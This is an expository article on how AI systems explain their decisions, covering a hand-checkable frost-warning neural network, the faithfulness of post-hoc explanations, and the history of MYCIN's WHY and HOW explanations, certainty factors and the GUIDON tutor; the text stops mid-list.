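# How AI systems explain their decisions: from rule-based programs to deep learning

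## What an explanation architecture is

An explanation architecture is the set of parts that lets an AI system give reasons for its output. Those parts record the reasons, recover them afterwards or construct them, and then present them to a person. The links between these parts and the part that makes the decision belong to the architecture too. In a program that advises doctors, the architecture may be a log of the rules that the program used and a screen on which the doctor can look them up. In a bank it may be a second program that probes the first one and estimates what counted against an applicant. (The phrase has a narrower use in *Explaining Explanations* (2018), where it covers only methods for systems that people cannot read.)

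People want explanations for different reasons. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) lists four: assurance that a conclusion is sound, persuasion when the conclusion is unexpected, training, and debugging. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer, legal reason: the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Legal scholars disagree about how far that right reaches.

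Three things define any explanation architecture: where the content of the explanation comes from, how closely that content follows the process that made the decision, and who receives the explanation.

An explanation's content may come from rules that the program consulted, background knowledge that experts stored beside those rules, a second model that imitates the first, or measurements inside the deciding program. A language model can also write the explanation. Explanations also vary in how closely they follow the deciding process. One that quotes the rule the program applied follows it closely. At the other extreme, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a component that learns from human-written explanations to generate text about another model's decisions. This text may convince a reader, but it isn't guaranteed to match what the other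 model did.

*Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018) divides the recipients of explanations into developers, who need to find faults in the software, and users, who want to know whether to trust its output. Recipients also differ in how much time they have. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an official facing an imminent disaster, who needs a short explanation, with a loan officer, who can work through a longer one. The survey also found that few of the methods it covered took the user's expertise into account, and that none came with a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation.

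### One frost warning, computed in two ways

A program that warns gardeners of frost could store its knowledge as an if-then rule, which joins conditions to a conclusion, such as "if the night is cold and the sky is clear, warn of frost." A separate program, the inference engine, compares each rule's conditions with the known facts and adds the conclusion when all the conditions hold. It can also work backwards, starting with the question of whether frost is likely, finding the rule that would answer it, and asking the user about the sky.

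Programs of this type, whose rules encode the knowledge of human specialists, are called expert systems. Confalonieri and colleagues divide them into a knowledge base, a rule interpreter and an interface for the user's queries. Because the rules are stored in the knowledge base as data, separate from the interpreter, an explanation facility can read them too. Keith Darlington, writing for BBVA OpenMind, illustrates this with a rule that links high alcohol and salt intake to high blood pressure. When the user asks how the program reached its conclusion, it prints the two facts the user entered and the rule that joined them. When the user asks why it needs the patient's weekly alcohol intake, it prints the rule whose condition it is checking. Such a program is a transparent system, meaning that it stores its decision steps in a form a person can read.

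A neural network can reach the same frost warning by arithmetic. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple transformation to the sum, and passes it on. Units are called hidden if they lie between the input and the output. A training procedure, rather than a person, normally sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers.

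The following network is small enough to check by hand, and its weights are chosen for illustration. Let x1 be 1 on a cold night and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be 1 under a clear sky and 0 otherwise. The output is

0.5·max(0, x1 + x2) − 0.5·max(0, x1 − x2) − 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1)

Each "max" is one hidden unit, and it turns any negative sum into zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. There are four possible nights:

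| Cold (x1) | Clear (x2) | max(0, x1 + x2) | max(0, x1 − x2) | max(0, x2 − x1) | Output | Rule's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | no warning |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0 | no warning |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0 | no warning |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 | warning |

If an output of 1 means a warning, the network agrees with the rule in every case, and every number in it is visible. Yet no hidden unit represents "cold and clear". One unit counts how many of the conditions hold, so it is also active on a cold, cloudy night. The other two respond to mismatches, one when the night is cold but not clear and the other when it is clear but not cold. The network applies the rule only at the output, which subtracts the mismatches from the count.

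A patient reader can work that out for three hidden units and four nights. Twenty yes-or-no inputs would give more than a million cases, and practical networks have up to billions of weights.

A network need not be this awkward. The single unit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) gives 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, prove that the same construction works for any number of conditions. Here one unit does state the rule. But ordinary training looks only at the outputs, and on the four nights both networks have the same outputs, so it has no reason to prefer the legible one. (They come apart between 0 and 1. If a sensor reports 0.5 for cold and 0.5 for clear, the three-unit network outputs 0.5 and the single unit outputs 0.)

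A weight also doesn't mean much on its own. If you multiply the weights going into a ReLU unit by ten and divide the weight coming out of it by ten, the network's output stays the same. The first term of the frost network then becomes 0.05·max(0, 10·x1 + 10·x2), and someone looking for the importance of cold would find a weight of 10 instead of 1. This rescaling is one of the simplest ways in which different networks compute the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, work out all the ways this can happen for ReLU networks, including cases in which the number of layers differs.

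Even complete access to a tiny network's workings may not settle how to interpret it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then enumerated the candidate explanations. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single part could be consistently interpreted as several different sets of logic gates. This matters little to an engineer who only wants to predict or alter the network's behaviour, since any interpretation that works will do, but it is a problem for someone who wants the one reason for an output.

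### Two senses of "black box"

People call a system a black box when they cannot follow its decision steps, either because the owner hides the steps or because the steps are visible, as in the frost network, but the numbers have no readable meaning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same distinction, describing a black box as either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the term only for models whose owners conceal the parameters and structure, and call the rest white boxes. They add that knowing the parameters does not by itself make a model explainable.

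Disclosure removes only one of these obstacles, secrecy. A company that keeps the one-line frost rule on a private server runs a black box, but it could fix that by publishing the rule. If its system were a model with a billion weights, publishing the weights would still leave customers with a black box, because they couldn't read them.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Its calculation is secret and uses more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. An algorithm found those rules in data, so they are also a learned model. The case refutes the idea that accuracy always requires a black box, but it doesn't show how often a readable model can match an unreadable one on images or language, where deep networks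 have had their largest gains.

### What an explanation describes

A trace is the record of the steps that a program took in one run. For the frost program, it might contain three entries: the user entered "cold", the user entered "clear", the rule applied. Nothing in it explains why a clear sky matters. That requires a justification, which is the reason a step or rule is sound. Here, the justification is that clouds return some of the heat that the ground gives off at night, so the ground cools faster under a clear sky. Southwick writes that "shallow rules give shallow explanations". The expert who wrote the frost rule knew the physics, but the program works without it and so can't provide it as an explanation.

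Southwick gives the example of a car repair program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter. The trace cites the spluttering engine and the rule that connects spluttering with the filter. The justification, which Southwick calls a "deep explanation", is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. The example also introduces another type, the strategic explanation, which tells why a system pursued its goals and questions in a given order. Here, the program checked the fuel system before the other subsystems because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. A designer can produce traces with only the rules and a log, but strategic explanations require an explicit record of how the program orders its tasks, and justifications require a causal model of engines.

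All of these can concern one decision or the whole system, and an explanation that is right for one decision can be wrong for the system. On clear nights the frost network's output depends only on temperature, so "it warned because it was cold" is a fair explanation of a warning on a cold, clear night. It is wrong as an explanation of the whole network because it doesn't hold on cold, cloudy nights.

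### Explanations from outside, and whether to believe them

When a model has no readable steps, its builders often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. One such method uses a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one, either over all inputs or near one input. Guidotti and colleagues measure a surrogate's fidelity by how well its outputs match those of the original. For example, the surrogate "warn if cold" matches the frost network on three nights out of four, a fidelity of 75 percent. Other methods compute an attribution, a score for how much each input or internal part contributed to the output.

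Builders can also avoid the problem by using a model that is interpretable by design, meaning a learned model whose decision steps people can read. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of such interpretability need to be checked, and cite attention as an example, a network component that weighs parts of the input against each other. Researchers treated those weights as built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on them. Another source of explanations is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer.

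Faithfulness and plausibility are two largely independent qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how right it seems to its reader. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a surrogate could imitate the model's predictions with a rule about race. A judge who took that rule as the model's reason would be mistaken, however closely the rule matched its predictions.

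Jacovi and Goldberg argue that helping people make better decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful. In their example, a tool highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, doubt the others, and make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to what the model used.

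Matching outputs don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The frost networks cast doubt on that assumption. As a surrogate for the three-unit network, the rule "If cold and clear, warn" gives the correct output on all four nights, but it misdescribes the steps, since the network counts and subtracts.

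Rudin goes further and argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the model unnecessary. This is a strong argument against a surrogate meant to stand in for a whole model, but a weaker one against an account of a single decision. A trace from a program with a thousand rules can list only the two that applied and still be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and measuring it for particular models, tasks and inputs.

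### Early systems and transparent systems

Preece places the classical period of explanation research between the 1970s and the early 1990s. The best-known program of that period is MYCIN, which could list the rules behind a medical diagnosis. Interest in explanation declined along with expert systems and returned with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI in August 2016, and its projects began in May 2017. The European data protection rules took effect a year later, and general-purpose language models became widespread in the 2020s.

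These dates do not mark a simple shift from transparent systems to black boxes. In 1943, three decades before MYCIN, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of artificial neurons that compute logical functions. By the 1990s, researchers were trying to extract if-then rules from trained networks that they could not read. MYCIN itself was opaque in places. Preece notes that the program code behind its lists of recommended drugs played no part in its explanations.

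People are still building readable models. In September 2026, Ghoukasian and Kratsios published a method that learns a circuit of AND, OR and exclusive-or gates from examples, then converts it into a neural network, so the network's logic is known from the start. In their experiments, these networks performed better than conventionally trained ones of the same size in several settings, mostly where examples were scarce, and worse in others. The method handles only functions of yes-or-no inputs.

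## MYCIN: explaining a diagnosis from the rules it used

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with severe infections. A group at Stanford University started building it in the early 1970s. Its members included the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had taken up computer science. Axline suggested the name, after the ending "-mycin" that many antibiotics share.

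Choosing an antibiotic takes four steps. The doctor decides whether the infection needs treatment, works out which organism is causing it, lists the drugs that act against that organism, and picks the best one given the patient's allergies, kidney function and age. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's later book on the project, explains why identifying the organism is hard. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more, and the patient may be too ill to wait. Until then the doctor has only early clues, such as the organism's shape and how it takes a stain. The chapter also cites a 1972 study of 1,035 patients at a community hospital, 340 of whom received antimicrobial drugs. A panel of experts judged 13 percent of those treatment decisions rational and 66 percent clearly irrational.

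### From a goal to a question

MYCIN had about 200 if-then rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, and it worked backwards through them. Every consultation began with a single goal rule for recommending treatment. Its first condition was that the patient had an organism requiring therapy. Shortliffe traces the next steps in *Details of the Consultation System*. To test that condition, the program searched for relevant rules and found Rule 090, which said that an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. The program's next goal was to determine whether the organism was significant. One of the rules for that goal, Rule 038, depended on whether the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could infer where the culture came from, so the program asked the doctor.

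Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, did this by calling each other. MONITOR checked a rule's conditions one at a time and called FINDOUT whenever a fact was missing. For a laboratory result, FINDOUT prompted the doctor first and used rules only if the doctor didn't know. For a fact that required judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first. MONITOR checked the conditions of each of these rules in turn, and the chain grew until it reached facts that the doctor could supply. MONITOR dropped a rule at its first false condition, so the doctor didn't have to answer questions that only the later conditions would have raised.

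Backward reasoning made explanation much easier, because nearly every question on the screen had a rule behind it. A program that ran through a fixed questionnaire would have no such reason to give. But according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter of the same book, the team chose backward reasoning largely so that the program could control the conversation. It could then ask for answers of one or two words, and never had to interpret a doctor's free description of a patient. The drawback was that doctors couldn't volunteer a crucial fact and had to wait until the program asked for it.

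### Rules that a program can read

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that printed the rule being tested, in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings the researchers realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would explain at least part of why the program had asked a question. Randall Davis, a graduate student, then turned RULE into a command called WHY, added another called HOW, and made the program keep a record of the whole consultation. This work was the start of his thesis program, TEIRESIAS, which helped medical experts add knowledge to the rule base.

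Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe MYCIN's design as of 1977 in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The team wrote every rule from a library of 60 primitives, small building blocks such as SAME, which tests whether a property has a certain value, and CONCLUDE, which records a conclusion. Each primitive had an English template with blanks. The templates translated Rule 009, for example, roughly as follows: if the organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus (spherical), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups.

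The templates also let the program search its rules. CONCLUDE had separate slots for the object, the property, the value, the certainty of the rule's conditions and the strength of the rule. To find every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, the program went through its stored list of rules about identity and kept those with *Neisseria* in the value slot.

Templates saved the team from writing a description of each rule by hand. A new rule made from existing primitives needed nothing extra, and editing a rule also changed its explanation. For example, the 1975 version of Rule 037 that Shortliffe prints has no condition about where the patient caught the infection. The version that Scott and colleagues print has one, and MYCIN could explain the resulting question without anyone writing an explanation for it.

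The record of the consultation was called the history tree. It had a node for each goal, and the node stored the question that the program had asked, the rules it had tried, which of them had succeeded, and why the others had failed. When a rule raised a new goal, that goal became a branch below the node. Scott and colleagues give a fragment, which looks like this in simplified form:

- Goal: identity of the organism (question 7; Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded)
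  - Goal: gram stain of the organism (question 11)
  - Goal: category of the organism (Rule 037 succeeded)
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital (question 15)

Routines called specialists used the tree to answer questions. Each specialist handled one type, such as how MYCIN had reached a value, how it had used a fact, or why it had never looked for a fact. The specialist found the relevant entries and filled in a sentence template.

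The specialists could read the rules but not the code of the rule interpreter, so the programmers wrote what they knew about the interpreter into each specialist by hand. When MYCIN printed a rule, it was translating the same rule it had used. But its explanations of why it had tried or skipped a rule were right only as long as the programmers updated the specialists to match the interpreter.

### WHY climbs the tree and HOW descends it

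Question 15 in the published consultation was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN restated the doctor's query as it had interpreted it, explained that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and printed Rule 037 in two parts. Three conditions were already established: the gram stain was negative, the organism was rod-shaped, and it was facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The remaining condition was that the patient had *not* caught the infection in hospital. If that held, there would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Splitting the rule let the doctor see what would follow from the answer.

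When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one level and explained that Rule 003 used the category to determine the organism's identity. That rule compares the organism with the known members of its category and gives a certainty of 0.9 to those that match it in oxygen needs and growth pattern. Typing WHY more times would have led up to the goal rule.

The HOW command worked in the other direction. MYCIN numbered each line of its explanation, so the doctor could type HOW 1.3 to find out how it had established that the organism was facultative. The reply cited Rule 027, which had given a certainty of 0.8 to "facultative" and 0.2 to "anaerobic" (growing without oxygen). When the doctor typed HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered. A doctor who spotted a mistyped finding this way could correct it by typing CHANGE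 and the question's number.

The exchange also shows that MYCIN used the word "established" loosely. It applied the word to a fact with a certainty of 0.8, and Shortliffe explains that a condition counted as true whenever its certainty exceeded 0.2, a threshold the team picked by trial. A doctor had to type HOW to see how certain an established fact was.

### Explaining a conclusion that MYCIN did not reach

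Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN matched their words against a dictionary of about 1,400 terms and against some 50 sentence patterns to decide which specialist routine should produce the answer. The matching was crude, and new users took some time to learn how to phrase their questions.

In one of the published questions, a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The history tree records only what happened, so the specialist first retrieved every rule that could conclude "streptococcus" and found only one, Rule 033. It then found that MYCIN had never tried this rule, because the rule's second clause required a spherical organism and MYCIN had already recorded that clause as false. When the doctor asked why the organism couldn't be spherical, the answer was that it was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape.

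A rule could also go unused without having a false clause, either because MYCIN never needed it or because it led in a circle. In one example, MYCIN tried Rule 021 to find an organism's identity. That rule led through two others to the organism's category, but Rule 112, one of the rules for finding the category, required the identity. MYCIN skipped Rule 112 and offered to print the whole circle. The specialists could also handle a question with a mistaken premise. If a doctor asked why the organism wasn't *E. coli* when MYCIN had concluded that it was, the reply explained how MYCIN had reached that conclusion.

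MYCIN's answer identified precisely which clause had blocked a rule, but other clauses might have blocked it too, because MYCIN stopped checking a rule as soon as one condition failed. Even if the organism had been spherical, Rule 033 might still have failed on a later clause.

To answer general questions, MYCIN could use what Davis called rule models, which are summaries that TEIRESIAS produced from groups of rules. When asked how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, MYCIN listed five rules and added that such rules usually mention the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape, and that the last two tend to appear together. This describes the pattern in the experts' rules without explaining why they wrote them that way.

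### Certainty factors

The decimals in these examples are certainty factors, numbers from −1 to +1 that express how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A factor of +1 means the conclusion is certainly true, −1 means it is certainly false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out. The experts assigned a factor to each rule, and doctors could attach one to their own answers. MYCIN also expressed the rules' factors in words, calling the evidence "strongly suggestive" at 0.8 or more, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below 0.4.

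MYCIN calculated the certainty of a rule's conclusion by multiplying the certainty of the rule's least certain condition by the rule's certainty factor. In Shortliffe's example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 has three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The lowest is 0.6, so the conclusion has a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Often several rules supported the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive factors x and y with the formula x + y × (1 − x). If one rule contributes 0.6 and another 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves the belief 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. The order of the rules does not matter, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. The total can never exceed 1.

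MYCIN's explanations also included these sums. When a doctor asked how it had identified an organism as *E. coli*, it listed three rules with the cumulative certainty after each one: 0.47 after Rule 021, 0.55 after Rule 084 and 0.74 after Rule 003. It also reminded the doctor that they had earlier entered *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. The running totals are accurate, but they're a poor guide to how much each rule mattered. Rule 084 raised the total by only 0.08 because it came after other evidence, but working the formula backwards shows that it would have contributed about 0.15 on its own. In the example with 0.6 and 0.5, the weaker rule adds 0.2 if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes first.

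MYCIN's team first tried to treat certainty factors as probabilities but gave that up, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Certainty factors still became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty Factor Model*. But *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that their original definition is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's limits and favoured belief networks, which resemble it but rest on probability theory. So when a doctor read "0.74", the number accurately reported the result of MYCIN's calculation but may not have been the right degree of confidence.

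### What a quoted rule guarantees and what it assumes

MYCIN's main guarantee is that its explanations quote the rules it actually used. The history tree records which rules succeeded, so the explanation is faithful on that point. If a rule is medically wrong, the doctor can see it and object.

The guarantee covers only what the rules did, not the program code behind the drug lists that Preece mentions. The team later adapted some of its specialised code, including the part that calculated doses, so that the program could explain those results too.

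The design also assumes that readers will accept a rule without further justification. Rule 037 treats an infection caught outside hospital as evidence of enterobacteriaceae, but doesn't explain the connection. A specialist in infectious disease can supply the missing medical reasoning or dispute it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls this reasoning "support knowledge" and adds that its absence matters most in teaching, where students can't be expected to know the rules already.

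### What doctors asked for

When Stanford held a course for doctors on AI in medicine in August 1980, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians for *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for the course. The other 61 responded to a mailing sent to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, a response rate of 41 percent. They asked the doctors which medical uses of computers they would accept, what effects they expected, and what an advice-giving system should be able to do. For the last question, the doctors rated 15 statements on a scale from −2 to +2.

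The ability to explain diagnoses and treatment decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time came second, with 1.14. Never making an error in treatment planning averaged −0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. The doctors were willing to accept a system that sometimes errs, as human consultants do, though this doesn't mean they were indifferent to accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that they would reject a system that gives advice dogmatically.

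All the mailed questionnaires went to doctors connected with one medical centre, and nearly all the doctors on the course were academics or had academic ties. Teach and Shortliffe concede that they can't be certain the results hold for the whole country, though they see no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently. A more serious limit is that the survey recorded what doctors said they wanted, and 46 percent of them had no experience of computing. It couldn't show that explanations change whether doctors use a system or how well they treat patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* acknowledges that only controlled studies in a clinic could have shown whether explanations made a difference, and that the MYCIN team had been relying on intuition.

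### How good the advice was

The MYCIN team's *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) compared the program's advice with that of human prescribers on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

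Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
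|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest of the ten prescribers, while the five specialists averaged 55.5 percent. It beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all ten were equally good, but the student's low score may have contributed as much to that result as MYCIN's high one. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed at the level of the specialists. It was also fairly sparing with drugs. The treatment that the patients actually received also covered every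 treatable organism, but often used several broad-spectrum drugs where one or none would have been enough.

The winning score was only 65 percent, mainly because the evaluators disagreed with one another. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, for example, MYCIN and four of the evaluators recommended penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

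Yu and colleagues used only ten cases, which they chose to be diverse and hard, so the results may not carry over to routine patients. The evaluators also saw only prescriptions, so the study supports MYCIN's advice but did not test its explanations.

### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely to treat patients, even though it gave good advice and could explain it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes this mostly to practical obstacles. Most physicians felt no need for help choosing antibiotics. A doctor who did want help would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

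The project also had its own troubles. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in designing new systems than in installing MYCIN.

MYCIN's developers applied what they had learned about doctors' limited time to their next medical program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy. It replaced a form that doctors were already filling in by hand and took only five to seven minutes at the terminal. A Stanford cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981.

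Active research on MYCIN had stopped by late 1978, and the team kept the program only for demonstrations and student projects. Over the next five years, new antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections, but nobody added them to the rules. If a doctor had asked MYCIN in 1983 which drugs it would consider for *E. coli*, the answer would have accurately reported its stored knowledge without showing that this knowledge was out of date.

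## GUIDON and NEOMYCIN: when the rules could not teach

GUIDON was a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students how to diagnose infections. William Clancey, a graduate student who joined the MYCIN project in early 1975, built it for his thesis and had it running by early 1979. MYCIN's rules had taken four years of work with physicians, and the program could already explain how it used them. Clancey found that even if these explanations were good enough for a doctor in a consultation, they taught students surprisingly little. His attempt to work out why led to another program, NEOMYCIN, and to a detailed account of what the rules left out.

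### A tutor built on MYCIN's rules

A student could in principle have learned from MYCIN directly by typing WHY and HOW, but Clancey calls it a passive teacher in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*. The student would have had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to uncover all its reasoning, and MYCIN kept no record of what the student already knew.

In GUIDON the student played the consultant. The program described a patient in outline, and the student asked for more facts and proposed hypotheses. MYCIN had solved the case beforehand, so GUIDON could compare the student's questions with MYCIN's, and the student's hypotheses with the conclusions MYCIN's rules would give from the same facts. GUIDON used about 200 separate tutoring rules to decide when to help, quiz the student or move on. These rules didn't depend on medicine, and Clancey's group needed only about an hour to get GUIDON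 working with the rules of SACON, an expert system for structural engineering.

GUIDON also tried to infer which rules a student knew. In one case, a student suspected *Pseudomonas* in a patient with serious burns. The burns pointed to that organism, but so did the patient's white blood count and the fact that the infection began in hospital. The last two also pointed to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student hadn't mentioned, so GUIDON concluded that the student was thinking of the burns.

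This way of reading the rules sometimes went badly wrong. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes a session that he found pivotal. A student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis* as the cause of an infection, citing the patient's age, 34. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this organism. Yet MYCIN had a rule that linked ages 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*. GUIDON treated the student's reason as wrong because MYCIN hadn't yet settled the rule's other conditions and so had drawn no conclusion from it.

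A doctor would have seen that age was the point of that rule and that the other conditions only gave the context. Under another rule, a patient who is over 17 and an alcoholic may have a *Diplococcus* infection. The rule's author included age only so that the program wouldn't ask whether a child drinks, not as evidence of infection. Both rules have the same if-then form, which doesn't show whether a condition is evidence or is there only to prevent an unnecessary question.

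### Two rules with their reasons missing

The rule that first puzzled Clancey was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." (His later papers give the age as 7.) In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why it was so difficult to understand. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

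Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* fills in the missing steps. Tetracycline binds to developing bone, a process called chelation, and permanently discolours the child's teeth. People don't want discoloured teeth, so doctors avoid the drug. The rule omits both the chemistry and the social judgement. A doctor who knows them can also see when to break the rule. If a child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, the doctor may have to prescribe it despite the staining. Neither MYCIN nor a student who had learned only the rule could reason this way.

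MYCIN's Rule 543 applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It suggests *E. coli* (with a certainty of 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. This list looks arbitrary to a student because the rule omits the reason for it, which is that steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. A student who knew this could predict that other conditions that weaken the immune system would point to similar organisms, and MYCIN's rule for a low white blood count names the same three.

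Asking WHY repeatedly didn't reveal this fact. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The first WHY produced a rule that a patient who isn't a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second produced a rule that a patient who isn't immunosuppressed has definitely not received steroids, and the third produced Rule 543. The doctor answered no, and MYCIN concluded without asking that the patient had not received steroids. All three replies were accurate, but the first two rules reason backwards from effect to cause to save questions, so a student could read the whole chain without learning what steroids do.

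It is hard to decide how much of the missing reasoning to supply. An explanation of chelation, for example, soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches an idea they already know. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic come down to some undesirable change in the body, such as black teeth, and people already understand why that is undesirable.

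He tested this idea with a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, reproduces and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism and *Diplococcus*, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that the blood can carry it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

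### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Support is the rule's justification. Structure is the set of categories a person uses to organize facts and diagnoses. Strategy is the plan that brings a rule to mind at a particular moment.

| Layer | Steroids (Rule 543) | Tetracycline |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses | Consider the reasons against a drug before prescribing it |
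| Structure | Steroid use is one of the things that make a patient a compromised host, and compromised hosts get meningitis from unusual organisms | Age is one of several patient factors that can count against a drug |
| Inference rule | If the patient takes steroids, suspect *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas* | If the patient is under 8, don't prescribe tetracycline |
| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria already in the body can cause infection | The drug binds to developing bone and discolours the teeth |

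MYCIN's explanations came entirely from its inference rules. GUIDON also had some of the knowledge behind the rules, in short passages written by physicians. The passage attached to the rule about burns describes how bacteria colonise a burn over five days. GUIDON stored it as plain text, so the program could print the passage but not reason from it.

The amount of support that a rule needs depends on its type. Clancey found four kinds of justification in MYCIN:

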